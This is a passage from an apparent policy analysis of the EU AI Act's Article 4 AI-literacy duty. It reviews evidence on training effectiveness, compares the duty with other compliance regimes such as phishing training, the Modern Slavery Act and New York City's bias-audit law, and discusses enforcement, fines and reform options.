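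For the same reason, results from one model may not hold for the next. Puppart and Aru, the trials in Pakistan, and Fan and colleagues all used versions of GPT-4o, and the French pupils mostly used a smaller version of it. Newer models are far more capable. As errors become rarer, general suspicion will more often lead users to doubt correct answers, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Lessons about an old model's specific weaknesses will soon be out of date, but the habit of checking an important claim against another source should stay useful for longer. None of these experiments tested people who supervise an AI agent over dozens of steps, so they offer the wholesaler's developers very little direct guidance.

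The delays between training and testing were also short. Fan and colleagues and Puppart and Aru tested people straight after the lesson, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. An employer who trains staff once a year needs the effect to last for months, through software updates and busy periods. A test after two days cannot show that it will, though a lesson that had no effect by then would be unlikely to have one later.

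Larger workplace trials are under way. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) describes a plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees of a large European bank to receive AI training, email reminders, both or neither. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* covers more than 700 managers at a global bank's branches in Mexico and Spain, and is due to run until June 2027. These trials should give much better evidence on whether training changes ordinary work. But the 10,000-employee trial focuses on whether people adopt AI, keep using it and use it well. Adoption and continued use could rise even if staff accepted more wrong answers. To measure overreliance, the bank would also have to check a sample of the work for AI errors that staff let through.

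## Whether legal duties change what organisations do

A literacy duty can fail because an employer ignores it, or because the employer's course leaves staff as easily misled as before. The experiments on AI users show what a lesson can do once somebody holds it, but not whether a law makes employers hold lessons. Testing that requires comparing what organisations did before and after the law applied, or comparing them with similar organisations it did not cover. There is little such evidence on Article 4, but a good deal on older duties to train staff, publish statements and test software for bias.

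### AI training in European firms

The best survey comes from the IAB, the research institute of Germany's federal employment agency, which questions about 15,000 workplaces of all sizes every year. *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) reports answers from July to early November 2025, when Article 4 had applied for five to nine months. Among workplaces that used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, 27% offered staff training in it, 21% planned to, and 52% did neither.

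*Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), a report by the German digital industry association Bitkom, found that 54% of firms offered AI training. Bitkom polled 604 firms with at least 20 employees in the summer of 2025. Some 8% offered training to everyone, 21% to most of their staff and 25% to selected people. The total is twice the IAB's figure, even though it is a share of all the firms polled and only 36% of them used AI.

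Part of the gap probably comes from firm size. Bitkom left out the smallest firms, and the research institute IAW (2026) found that larger workplaces in the state of Baden-Württemberg more often support their use of AI with training or rules. Workers also reported less training to Bitkom than employers did. Of the 513 workers it surveyed in March and April 2025, 20% had taken AI training from their employer, 6% had been offered it but had not taken it, and 70% said their employer offered none. Some of the 70% will have worked in firms that do not use AI. In addition, an employer that trains only a few "selected" people counts as a training firm in the employer survey, even though most of its workers would be untrained in the worker survey.

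Smaller surveys add little. In interviews with 195 executives in Baden-Württemberg, 44% reported no AI courses (Stahl, *Brief study on AI in German companies*, 2026). An employers' training organisation ran that study and has some interest in finding a need for courses. By contrast, KPMG's *AI is transforming the German economy faster than expected* (2026) reports that 84% of German companies rate their employees as well or very well prepared for AI. The results could differ because the surveys cover different companies and because people can learn without a course. But the 84% figure measures managers' confidence, which may not reflect employees' literacy.

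Many employers may not have known they had a duty. In Bitkom's survey, 36% of firms used AI but only 23% thought the AI Act applied to them as users. Another 30% were still checking and 11% had not looked into it. So at least a third of the firms using AI did not realise, or were not sure, that the Act applied to them. A law can hardly change the behaviour of a firm that has never heard of it, except through a supplier, adviser or customer who has.

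None of this shows whether training rose after February 2025. The IAB first asked about generative AI in 2025, so it has no earlier figure. Bitkom compares AI use, but not training, with 2024. The nearest comparison from outside the EU is *One in Three Companies Already Mandate AI Training* (2025) by CompTIA, a technology industry body that sells IT certificates. About a third of the companies in its research required AI training, and 46% of respondents thought training was "not needed yet". Without a breakdown by country, the figure does not show what employers do where no law requires training.

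### The law or the spread of AI

A clear rise in training would not prove that Article 4 caused it, because AI use has also grown. Friedrich and Kagerl estimate that the share of German workplaces using generative AI grew from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. If 27% of the workplaces using it had offered training in both years, the share of all workplaces offering training would have risen from 1.4% to 6.5%, nearly fivefold, even if the law had no effect.

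Counting only workplaces that use AI removes this problem but leaves others. Software became more capable, sellers of courses advertised harder, and managers who bought expensive licences wanted people to use them. All this happened outside the EU as well, which suggests a comparison:

effect of the law = (EU after − EU before) − (non-EU after − non-EU before)

In an invented example, if the share of AI-using firms that train staff rose from 15% to 30% in Germany and from 15% to 26% in the United States, the law's estimated effect would be 4 percentage points, the difference between the two increases. The United States is a reasonable comparison because German firms use generative AI about as much as American ones, according to European Investment Bank data that Friedrich and Kagerl cite. Researchers would have to ask the same question in both places and compare firms of similar size and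 industry.

They would also need to choose the "before" date carefully. The AI Act became law in mid-2024, so a cautious German bank might have started its courses months before February 2025. A multinational that trains its German staff because of Article 4 may give the same course in Ohio, which would hide some of the law's effect. Other changes in the United States since 2024 could also affect the comparison. It would be imperfect, but far better than a survey of German firms alone. Training could be compared again before and after August 2026, when national authorities began to supervise the duty. If training in the EU pulls ahead of training in the United States only after that date, firms were probably waiting for supervision to begin.

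### Phishing training at a hospital system

Many organisations already make staff take courses on phishing emails, another way people can be misled through a computer. These emails trick people into clicking on a harmful link or giving away a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system, over eight months in 2023.

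The hospital required all employees to take an online security course once a year, and in an average month 83.7% of them were up to date. The requirement worked fairly well at getting people to take the course, but employees who had just finished it clicked on fake phishing emails about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier or were overdue.

That comparison does not quite prove the course was useless. The hospital did not randomise when people took it, and nearly everyone had taken it at some point. If the first course had a lasting benefit, the result would look the same. Ho and colleagues think this unlikely, since earlier studies found that the benefits of such training faded within months.

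A second part of the study did assign employees to groups at random. Each month the hospital sent them a fake phishing email. In four training groups, employees who clicked saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, either general or about the email they had just fallen for. In a fifth group, those who clicked saw only an error message. Over the following months, the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the error-message group. The choice of email made a much bigger difference. About 2% of recipients fell for a message about a login problem, while 31% fell for one about holiday policy.

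More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking on a fake phishing email than those who opened one but didn't finish. However, finishing required answering every question, so those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who finished several of the plain advice pages did worse with each one, perhaps because only those who kept clicking on the fake emails had the chance to finish several.

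An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), followed some 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found that voluntary training after someone fell for a fake email did not help. In the group that got the training page, 801 people fell for two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the group that did not.

But the content of a course can affect how well it works. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 students and staff at a university. Some learned rules for spotting suspicious emails, some had "mindfulness" training, which teaches people to pause and think about what the sender wants from them, and some had no training. The mindfulness group was harder to fool than either of the other groups. Including pictures in the material made no significant difference.

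All these studies count clicks on fake emails, so an employee who deletes every message from the personnel department, real or not, would get a perfect score. Phishing also differs from ordinary AI use because an attacker is trying to defeat what staff have learned. The hospital's experience is still a fair warning about Article 4, because an authority that asked for the hospital's attendance records would have seen a well-run programme.

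### Harassment and diversity training

American employers have given anti-discrimination training for decades, partly to protect themselves in court. The law requires some of it. Since 2005, for example, California has required larger employers to give supervisors two hours of sexual harassment training every two years. This is the closest existing legal requirement to the four-hour AI course that the EU chose not to mandate.

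*The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) examined harassment training at 805 American companies over 32 years by tracking how many women became or remained managers. It used this measure because women often leave a job after harassment. Reports of harassment are a less reliable measure, since many victims never report it and a good course may lead more of them to do so. The number of women managers tended to rise after companies trained managers to notice trouble and step in, but tended to fall after they introduced training for all employees, which mostly listed forbidden behaviour.

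In a 2016 article on diversity programmes, Dobbin and Kalev reported that five years after companies made diversity training compulsory for managers, the share of black women among managers had fallen by 9% on average, and white women, black men and Hispanic people had made no gains. Voluntary training was followed by gains for several groups. They believe that people resent being told what to think.

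These findings are correlations. A company may make training compulsory because it has just lost a lawsuit, and the problems that led to the lawsuit could also explain why women left. The researchers adjusted for many differences between companies, but could not adjust for all of them.

Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training*, avoided that weakness by running an experiment, though they tested a milder course. They randomly assigned about 3,000 volunteers from a global company's workforce to either an hour of online training on bias or an unrelated course. The training improved the attitudes of people who had been less supportive of women, but not their behaviour. Some behaviour did change among people who were already supportive. A survey after the session would have picked up only the change in attitudes.

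Article 4 binds employers but does not oblige employees to attend training. An employer can therefore make a course voluntary, as long as it takes suitable measures for everyone who uses AI. If Dobbin and Kalev are right about resentment, making courses voluntary is worthwhile, but the comparison with diversity training is limited because a recruiter who learns that her software makes mistakes has less reason to feel accused than a manager who learns that he might be prejudiced.

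### The Modern Slavery Act

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 is a good test of a vague duty with almost no penalty. Businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a statement every year on what they have done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their own work and their supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its home page, but the company decides what the statement says. The Act suggested six topics without requiring any of them, and a company could lawfully state that it had done nothing.

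If a company published no statement, a minister could ask a court to order it to publish one. An independent review for the government by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss (2019) estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. Two years later the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit organisation that tracks the statements, still put the figure at 40%, and no minister had yet sought a court order. Both figures are estimates because the government had no list of the companies that had to report.

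Some 60% of companies did publish a statement, although they were unlikely to be punished for not doing so. Customers, investors and campaigners could see who had published, and that was apparently enough to persuade most companies to publish. Article 4 does not create even this pressure, because it does not require employers to publish anything about their training.

A company can publish modern slavery statements without preventing abuse in its supply chain. The online fashion company Boohoo had published such statements before newspapers reported on pay and conditions at its suppliers' factories in Leicester in 2020. A review that Boohoo commissioned from the barrister Alison Levitt found the allegations of low pay and bad conditions substantially true. This is only one company, but the case shows how little readers can learn from a statement about conditions in suppliers' factories.

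Researchers could test whether the duty changes what businesses do by comparing those just above the £36 million threshold with those just below it. Article 4 applies to organisations of every size, so it does not allow the same comparison.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, states precisely what employers must do, so it should work much better than these duties if vagueness is their main problem. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day.

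Local Law 144 requires the auditor to divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked for these documents at 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human decisions, and the employer judges whether it does. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, has never heard of the law, has decided that its tool falls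 outside it, or has done the audit and hidden it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where a missing document does not show whether the employer broke the law.

Employers can easily avoid the definition. A tool is covered if, for instance, the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Suppose the furniture wholesaler's recruiters worked in New York and gave the ranking 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and references 25%. The firm would need an audit. If it instead weighted the ranking and the interview at 37.5% each, it could argue that it no longer needed one, even though it would probably hire much the same people.

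Employers also have a reason to want to fall outside the law. A published audit with a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and the lawsuit might cost the employer far more than the city's fine. Nearly all the audits that the students found had ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results chose not to publish them.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for over a year and found 116 audits. These came from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software doesn't make the kind of decision the law covers, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is unlikely to disappear.

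Some of the published audits also used test data instead of the employer's own applicants, and many lacked the race or sex of a large number of people. In the example above, suppose that another 100 applicants did not state their sex and the tool passed 20 of them. The official ratio would still be 0.8, but if all 100 were women, the tool would have passed 60 of 200 women and the true ratio would be 0.6. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that tools which looked acceptable could often have had ratios below 0.8.

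New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The agency had not used its own enforcement handbook or consulted the city's technology office.

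So precision did not secure compliance, even though an impact ratio is easy to check. The law specified the audit exactly but defined only loosely who needed one, and the agency relied on complaints from applicants who could not know which software had rejected them. A precise law with a clear scope and active inspectors might still have worked well, but New York has not tested one.

Article 4 has nearly the opposite design. It leaves little doubt about which employers must act, but it barely specifies what they must do. A firm cannot avoid the duty by changing how much weight it gives a score. If an inspector finds that staff use a chatbot and the employer has taken no measures, the breach is clear. It is harder to judge whether an employer that has taken some measures has done enough.

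### Symbolic compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying employers that had taken steps to comply with the law. In *Working Law* (2016) she explains how civil rights laws, which banned discrimination but gave little guidance on how to prevent it, led companies to adopt policies, complaint procedures, special offices and training. These measures showed courts and the public that a company took the law seriously. Some reduced discrimination, but others left hiring, pay and promotion unchanged, which is what people usually mean by symbolic compliance.

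On her account, this can happen without anyone being cynical. The law is unclear, so managers ask personnel specialists and lawyers what to do. These advisers recommend what other companies have, and may exaggerate the legal danger of doing without it. The same policy soon becomes standard among respectable companies. Judges, who also need a way to tell careful employers from careless ones, then begin to treat the policy as proof of care, so companies in effect help to write the law that binds them. Edelman and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, studied federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more willing over time to accept such structures without asking whether they worked.

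Something similar could happen with AI literacy if course sellers persuade employers that a certificate is standard and if inspectors start asking for one. The European Commission has said that nobody needs a certificate, which offers some protection as long as national authorities repeat it.

An outsider can detect symbolic compliance by comparing the visible sign with something that is harder to fake. The hospital's training software recorded how many seconds people spent on each page, and Ho and colleagues learned more from those times than from the completion rate. If the wholesaler's records show that all 150 chatbot users completed a one-hour course, but half of them closed it within five minutes, the firm has certificates for training that those users did not take. An inspector could also ask a recruiter when she last overruled the ranking, and what happened next. If she has never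 done so in 2,000 applications, either the tool is extremely good or the course has not changed how she works.

Another sign is whether the organisation acts on what it learns. Suppose the recruiters discover in their course that the tool marks down people who have taken parental leave. A firm that complies in substance will complain to the supplier, change a setting or stop using the score, while one that complies symbolically will just record that the course took place. Comparing old and new versions of documents also helps to distinguish the two kinds of compliance, but Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers or auditors often put a new bias audit at the web address of the old one, so nobody could compare them unless somebody had saved a copy.

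None of these checks is conclusive on its own. A recruiter may overrule the tool often because she distrusts all software, and a firm may have nothing to fix. The best evidence is still a test of the work itself before and after training, but few firms will run one unless somebody asks.

### What a weak duty can leave behind

Defenders of weak duties reply that symbolic compliance can become useful. To comply on paper, a company has to make someone responsible for compliance, and that person needs a budget, joins a professional association and starts to ask awkward questions. When a stricter law arrives, the company already has someone who can carry it out.

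The best evidence comes from American employment law. In *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998), Dobbin and Sutton showed how vague federal laws on discrimination, safety and benefits led companies to set up specialist departments. Managers later forgot the departments' legal origin and defended them as good business. The departments therefore outlasted the fear of lawsuits that had led companies to create them, though their survival does not show that they achieved much for workers.

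*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training on its own did little to bring more women and black people into management. Making someone responsible, through a written plan, a committee or a full-time member of staff, worked best. Training also did more good in workplaces that had such a person or committee. For the wholesaler, the equivalent would be to name one manager who has to answer for how staff use the CV-ranking tool, and to let her change it. The finding only partly supports the defenders, because many of these workplaces wrote plans to avoid losing federal contracts, which is a much stronger threat than any under the Modern Slavery Act.

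The newer laws have also had some lasting effects. A year after the Modern Slavery Act's reporting duty began, a survey by Hult International Business School and the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities, found that twice as many chief executives and other senior managers were involved in the issue as before, though the companies that answered were probably among the keenest. Local Law 144 created a market for bias auditors, as *Null Compliance* notes, and Gerchick and colleagues used the 116 audits, poor as they are, to propose ten specific improvements. After the state's criticism, the city agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

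Edelman's work suggests a worse outcome, in which the people a weak law puts in charge also advise on the next law and may recommend whatever they already do. An auditor who sells impact ratios, for example, has little reason to ask for a law that requires something else. Whether new jobs and budgets strengthen or weaken a later rule probably depends on who holds them and whether those people can say no to a sales director.

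Researchers will be able to use Article 4 to test this once the stricter duty on overseers of high-risk systems applies in December 2027. If firms that made someone responsible for AI literacy in 2025 or 2026 are readier for that duty than similar firms that only bought a course, defenders of weak duties will have their first direct evidence from AI law. To make that comparison, someone would have to start recording now which approach each firm took.

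## Checking compliance and punishing a breach

Few firms will test whether their AI training works unless somebody asks, and market surveillance authorities have been responsible for asking since August 2026. An inspector checking compliance with Article 4 has to find out which AI systems a firm's staff use, what the firm has done to help them understand those systems, and whether it has done so little that it is breaking the law.

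### Who supervises Article 4

National authorities supervise nearly all employers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke publishes, its role covers the makers of those systems but not their customers. If the furniture wholesaler's chatbot comes from a company that also built the underlying model, the AI Office supervises that company and a national authority supervises the wholesaler.

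Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most were late. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists three of the eight, Spain, Luxembourg and Slovenia, as still needing a final national decision.

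The position had improved by September. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 30 countries (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and found 41 market surveillance authorities. Only Bulgaria and Iceland had no defined structure. So 26 of the 27 member states had a structure at least on paper, but this count does not show how many have inspectors, a budget and the power to impose penalties.

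About two thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators. The Act normally makes financial supervisors responsible for the high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services. A bank could therefore answer to one authority for its credit-scoring tool and to another for its office chatbot, even if it covers both in the same training programme.

Routine inspection will be rare. The Commission's cost estimate assumed that 222,750 firms with ten or more employees use AI. If every member state had ten inspectors, and each inspector checked 50 of these firms a year, a firm could expect a visit about once every 16 years. The authorities will probably depend on complaints, which any person or organisation may make if they have grounds to think somebody has broken the Act. An employee who has never had any training is well placed to complain about Article 4,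 but a rejected job applicant cannot see what the recruiter was taught.

### What an authority can ask for

The AI Act takes most of its enforcement powers from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety. That regulation allows an authority to demand documents and information, inspect premises without notice, start an investigation on its own initiative and order a firm to end a breach. Lawmakers designed these powers for goods such as toys and toasters, whose faults an inspector can find by examining the product. The Act extends them to all AI systems and to the organisations that supply or professionally use them.

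Enforcement powers designed for products are an awkward fit for staff training. The Act's main procedure for corrective action starts when an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and it ends, if necessary, with the authority taking that system off the market. This would be an odd response if an estate agency's chatbot worked well but its staff were untrained. The general power to order an end to a breach is more useful here, though a firm might dispute how far it extends to training.

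In its first letter to a firm, the authority could sensibly ask which systems people use, what the firm has done for each group of users and why it thought those measures suitable. The authority may request only data that it strictly needs. It can't treat a missing certificate or test as a breach, but it may well ask to see any test results the firm has.

### Three files

Suppose the authority's first case concerns a letting agency whose 30 employees answer tenants' emails with a chatbot that the agency pays for. The authority asks what the agency has done about AI literacy. The director replies that it has done nothing, because everybody knows how to use a chatbot.

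This breach is easy to prove. The authority must show that staff use AI on the agency's behalf and that the agency has taken no measures, and the director has admitted both. The case would be harder if he had replied that he told everyone at a Monday meeting to check the chatbot's answers. That would be a measure, though a minimal one, and Article 4 does not require a written record of it. The authority could then interview a few employees separately, and his account would look weak if none of them remembered the meeting. The case would also be harder if staff were using private accounts that the agency had forbidden, because the agency could deny that it was a deployer.

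In the second file, an insurer has shown the same 45-minute video to all 600 employees. Most of them use a chatbot for routine letters, but 40 claims handlers work with a tool that scores claims for fraud. The insurer may have considered what its staff know, how they use AI and whom it affects, and decided that one video was enough, so showing everyone the same video does not prove that it ignored these factors.

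The inspector should therefore ask for the reasoning and watch the video. If the provider warns in its instructions that the tool gives wrongly high scores to people who have recently moved house, and the video never mentions fraud scores, the insurer will struggle to explain how it considered the claims handlers or the customers. The authority can probably prove a breach for those 40 handlers without showing that any of them misjudged a claim. The video may well be adequate for the other 560 people.

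The third file begins with an injury at the clinic whose doctors use a chatbot to summarise letters from other hospitals. The clinic taught them for two hours, had them practise finding omitted allergies, and repeated the session after a software update. Six weeks later, a busy doctor trusted a summary that left out a penicillin allergy, and her patient ended up in intensive care.

On these facts, the clinic has not breached Article 4. It took measures that suited the staff, the tool and the patients, and it did not have to guarantee that those measures would work. The injury is a good reason for the authority to investigate, but to establish a breach it would have to find a fault in the measures themselves, for example that nobody had trained the night-shift doctors.

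Because Article 4 imposes an obligation of means, the easiest breach to prove here has no known victim, while the worst harm occurred without a breach. This makes the article a poor tool for punishing accidents, but it is better suited to getting inactive employers to start training their staff. The authority could order the letting agency to hold a session within a month on checking the chatbot's answers and protecting tenants' data. The agency would then know exactly what to do, and the authority could easily check whether it had done it. The Italian data protection authority similarly got results from OpenAI by turning general privacy principles into a list of demands.

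### Whether a breach can lead to a fine

The fines of €15 million and €35 million in Article 99 of the Act do not apply to an ordinary employer that breaches Article 4, although advertisements for AI courses often warn of them.

Article 99 sets three EU-wide maximum fines but does not list the literacy duty under any of them. The maximum for a large company is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of its worldwide annual turnover, while for a small or medium-sized firm it is the lower of the two. The last column of the table is based on an assumed turnover of €40 million for the wholesaler, which has 200 employees.

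| Breach | EU-wide maximum | Maximum for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as emotion recognition at work | €35 million or 7% | €2.8 million |
| Listed duties, including transparency and, from December 2027, competent oversight of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €1.2 million |
| Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €400,000 |
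| Article 4 | None | Depends on national law |

Provimedia, a company that sells training, makes the same correction. Its *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* calls the "35-million panic" over missing staff training factually wrong. The penalty in the third row of the table creates a strange incentive. There is no EU-wide maximum fine for a firm that has trained nobody and says so, while a firm that invents an attendance list could be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

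Cabral concluded in 2025 that the Act provided no fine for breaching Article 4, and called this "a strange scenario". The Digital Omnibus did not add Article 4 to the Act's list of breaches that carry fines. But Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. They can choose fines, warnings or non-monetary measures, as long as these are effective, proportionate and dissuasive and take account of small firms' economic viability. A country may therefore create its own fine for breaches of Article 4. It may also decide how far its public bodies can be fined, so a city council and a company whose staff are equally untrained could face different consequences.

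The advertised €15 million figure is right for some AI companies, but few of the people who see the advertisements run one. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to fine companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those that Article 99 does not list. If a chatbot maker with a turnover of €2 billion built its own model and did nothing about its staff's AI literacy, its maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or €60 million.

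National penalties are at different stages. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, and the Bundesnetzagentur became the market surveillance authority and complaints point the same day, four days before supervision began (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). In the bill published by the Bundestag, the government said the law would name the authorities, set out their tasks and provide rules for fine proceedings. These rules govern how an authority imposes a fine, but they do not make poor training an offence, which requires a provision in German law covering breaches of Article 4.

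Spain has had a specialised AI supervisor, AESIA, for longer, but its penalty law was still a bill before parliament in August 2026, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The legal magazine Economist & Jurist reports fines of up to €35 million for the most serious infringements, which matches the EU maximum for prohibited practices. Italy's contact point is the National Cybersecurity Agency, and the country's 2025 AI law left the detailed penalties to later government decrees.

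Ireland divides supervision among several bodies. In 2025, a commissioner from the regulator suggested that authorities might not pursue literacy failures on their own. According to Ropes & Gray (2025), the commissioner expected a failure to comply with Article 4 to count as an aggravating or mitigating factor in a wider case. The remark was made at a public event and isn't binding, but the forecast is plausible because an authority with few staff gains more from a case about a prohibited system than from one about missing literacy training.

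No investigation, order or fine under Article 4 appears to have been reported by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how strict the authorities will be, because supervision had begun only four months earlier and a first exchange of letters could take that long. The Commission has started with the makers of large models. On 1 September it sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The AI Office's rules of procedure for cases about AI systems were still a draft when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, commented on them in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, so clearer evidence should be available in 2027.

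### Literacy records in other disputes

A firm's training may matter more in cases that are not about Article 4. The law firm CMS warns in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* that people affected by a failure to comply could sue. They would have to rely on national law, usually by arguing that the firm was negligent, because the AI Act gives them no claim of their own.

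Failing to train staff helps to show a lack of care, but the claimant normally also has to show that the lack of care caused the loss, which is difficult. Suppose untrained claims handlers accept 60% of a tool's wrong recommendations and trained ones accept 40%. Of every 60 errors that untrained handlers accept, training would have prevented 20. If a customer lost money through one of the 60, the chance that training would have prevented her loss is one in three, and many courts require a probability above one half. Her claim would be stronger with evidence about her own case, for example that the tool made a well-known mistake that any decent course would have covered.

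Records can help either side. The clinic can use the records of its two sessions to show that it took care. But if they show that five doctors missed every planted allergy and nobody followed this up, they would be very strong evidence for a patient suing the clinic.

Training also affects fines for other breaches. When an authority sets a fine under Article 99, the factors it must consider include the firm's organisational measures and whether the breach was intentional or negligent. Data protection authorities consider similar factors. If an employee pastes customers' medical details into a public chatbot, the employer may be fined under the GDPR, but it will be in a much better position if it can show that it had taught the employee not to do this. This already gives firms, including the smallest, a stronger financial reason to train people than anything in Article 4.

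An employee may invoke Article 4 in an employment dispute. A recruiter dismissed for trusting a wrong score could argue that nobody had told her how the score worked. How much this helps her depends on national employment law, and the AI Act allows countries to protect workers further. Some countries already require a minimum number of training hours. Cuatrecasas notes that Portuguese companies must give employees at least 40 hours of continuing training a year. A court can count hours much more easily than it can judge whether a course suited its audience, but a recruiter could complete all 40 without any training on the software that ranks her applicants.

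### Making the duty easier to enforce

The recommendations that the AI Board must adopt could help the authorities somewhat, and they take little more than officials' time to produce. If the recommendations described what people should be able to do, inspectors in different countries could ask similar questions. For example, one could be that anyone who uses AI to assess other people should be able to explain when to disregard its output.

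The main objection is that the recommendations address governments and do not bind firms. The school framework that lawmakers suggested as a basis is not much help either. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists its four domains as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. An inspector can't use these to decide whether a claims handler knows enough about fraud scores.

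Lawmakers or regulators could instead set competence requirements for particular roles. Recruiters, for example, might have to know the ranking tool's documented weaknesses and be able to override a score. A similar requirement for claims handlers would have settled the insurer's file quickly. If each role's requirement cost €150,000 to research and agree, covering 12 roles would cost €1.8 million, and somebody would have to pay for updates whenever the tools changed much.

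These requirements face the usual objections to detailed rules. A list of 12 roles will be incomplete, and one person in a small firm may fill five of them. Employers might also train people only on the listed points. It would make sense to start with the few roles in which AI affects decisions about other people, since mistakes there do the most harm to those who had no say in using the system.

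Tests on real tasks would provide better evidence than either. The wholesaler could regularly test its recruiters with the exercise from their course, which contains six planted ranking errors. At €40 an hour, two hours for each of the eight recruiters and 20 hours of preparation would cost €1,440.

Such a small test is unreliable for individuals. If passing requires catching four of the six errors, a recruiter who catches 70% of errors in the long run would still fail about one time in four, while one who catches only 40% would pass nearly one time in five. The eight recruiters together face 48 planted errors, so a group that averages 70% would rarely be mistaken for one that averages 40%. An authority should therefore look at the group's result. This also fits Article 4 better, because it requires no specific level from any individual.

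A compulsory pass mark would turn the duty into an obligation of result, which lawmakers have just ruled out. They could still require certain firms to run a test and act on the results, whatever the score. A more serious objection is that honest testing creates evidence that others can use against the firm, and perhaps against its employees. A cautious lawyer might advise the wholesaler to make the test easy or not hold one. Authorities could reduce this risk by treating a bad result as a sign of care if the firm acted on it, and by asking for group scores without names.

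Safe harbours would help firms that mainly want certainty. A firm that took a set of published steps would be presumed to comply, as is a firm that follows a harmonised standard for a high-risk system. The Commission's practical examples create no such presumption, so lawmakers would have to amend Article 4 to add one. An authority could promise on its own not to pursue firms that follow its examples, but the US Chamber of Commerce's complaint about Colorado shows that businesses have little trust in a promise that does not bind the enforcer.

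Writing the steps would cost little compared with what firms now spend on advice. The bigger drawback is that many firms would do only what the safe harbour requires, including some that would otherwise have done more. The safe harbour could gradually become the fixed syllabus that Article 4 avoids.

Lawmakers could limit this by restricting the safe harbour to small firms that don't use AI in decisions about other people, and by ending the protection when a firm starts using a very different tool. The bakery could then follow an example that takes an hour and stop worrying about lawyers. The insurer would still have to explain why it thought one video was enough for its claims handlers.
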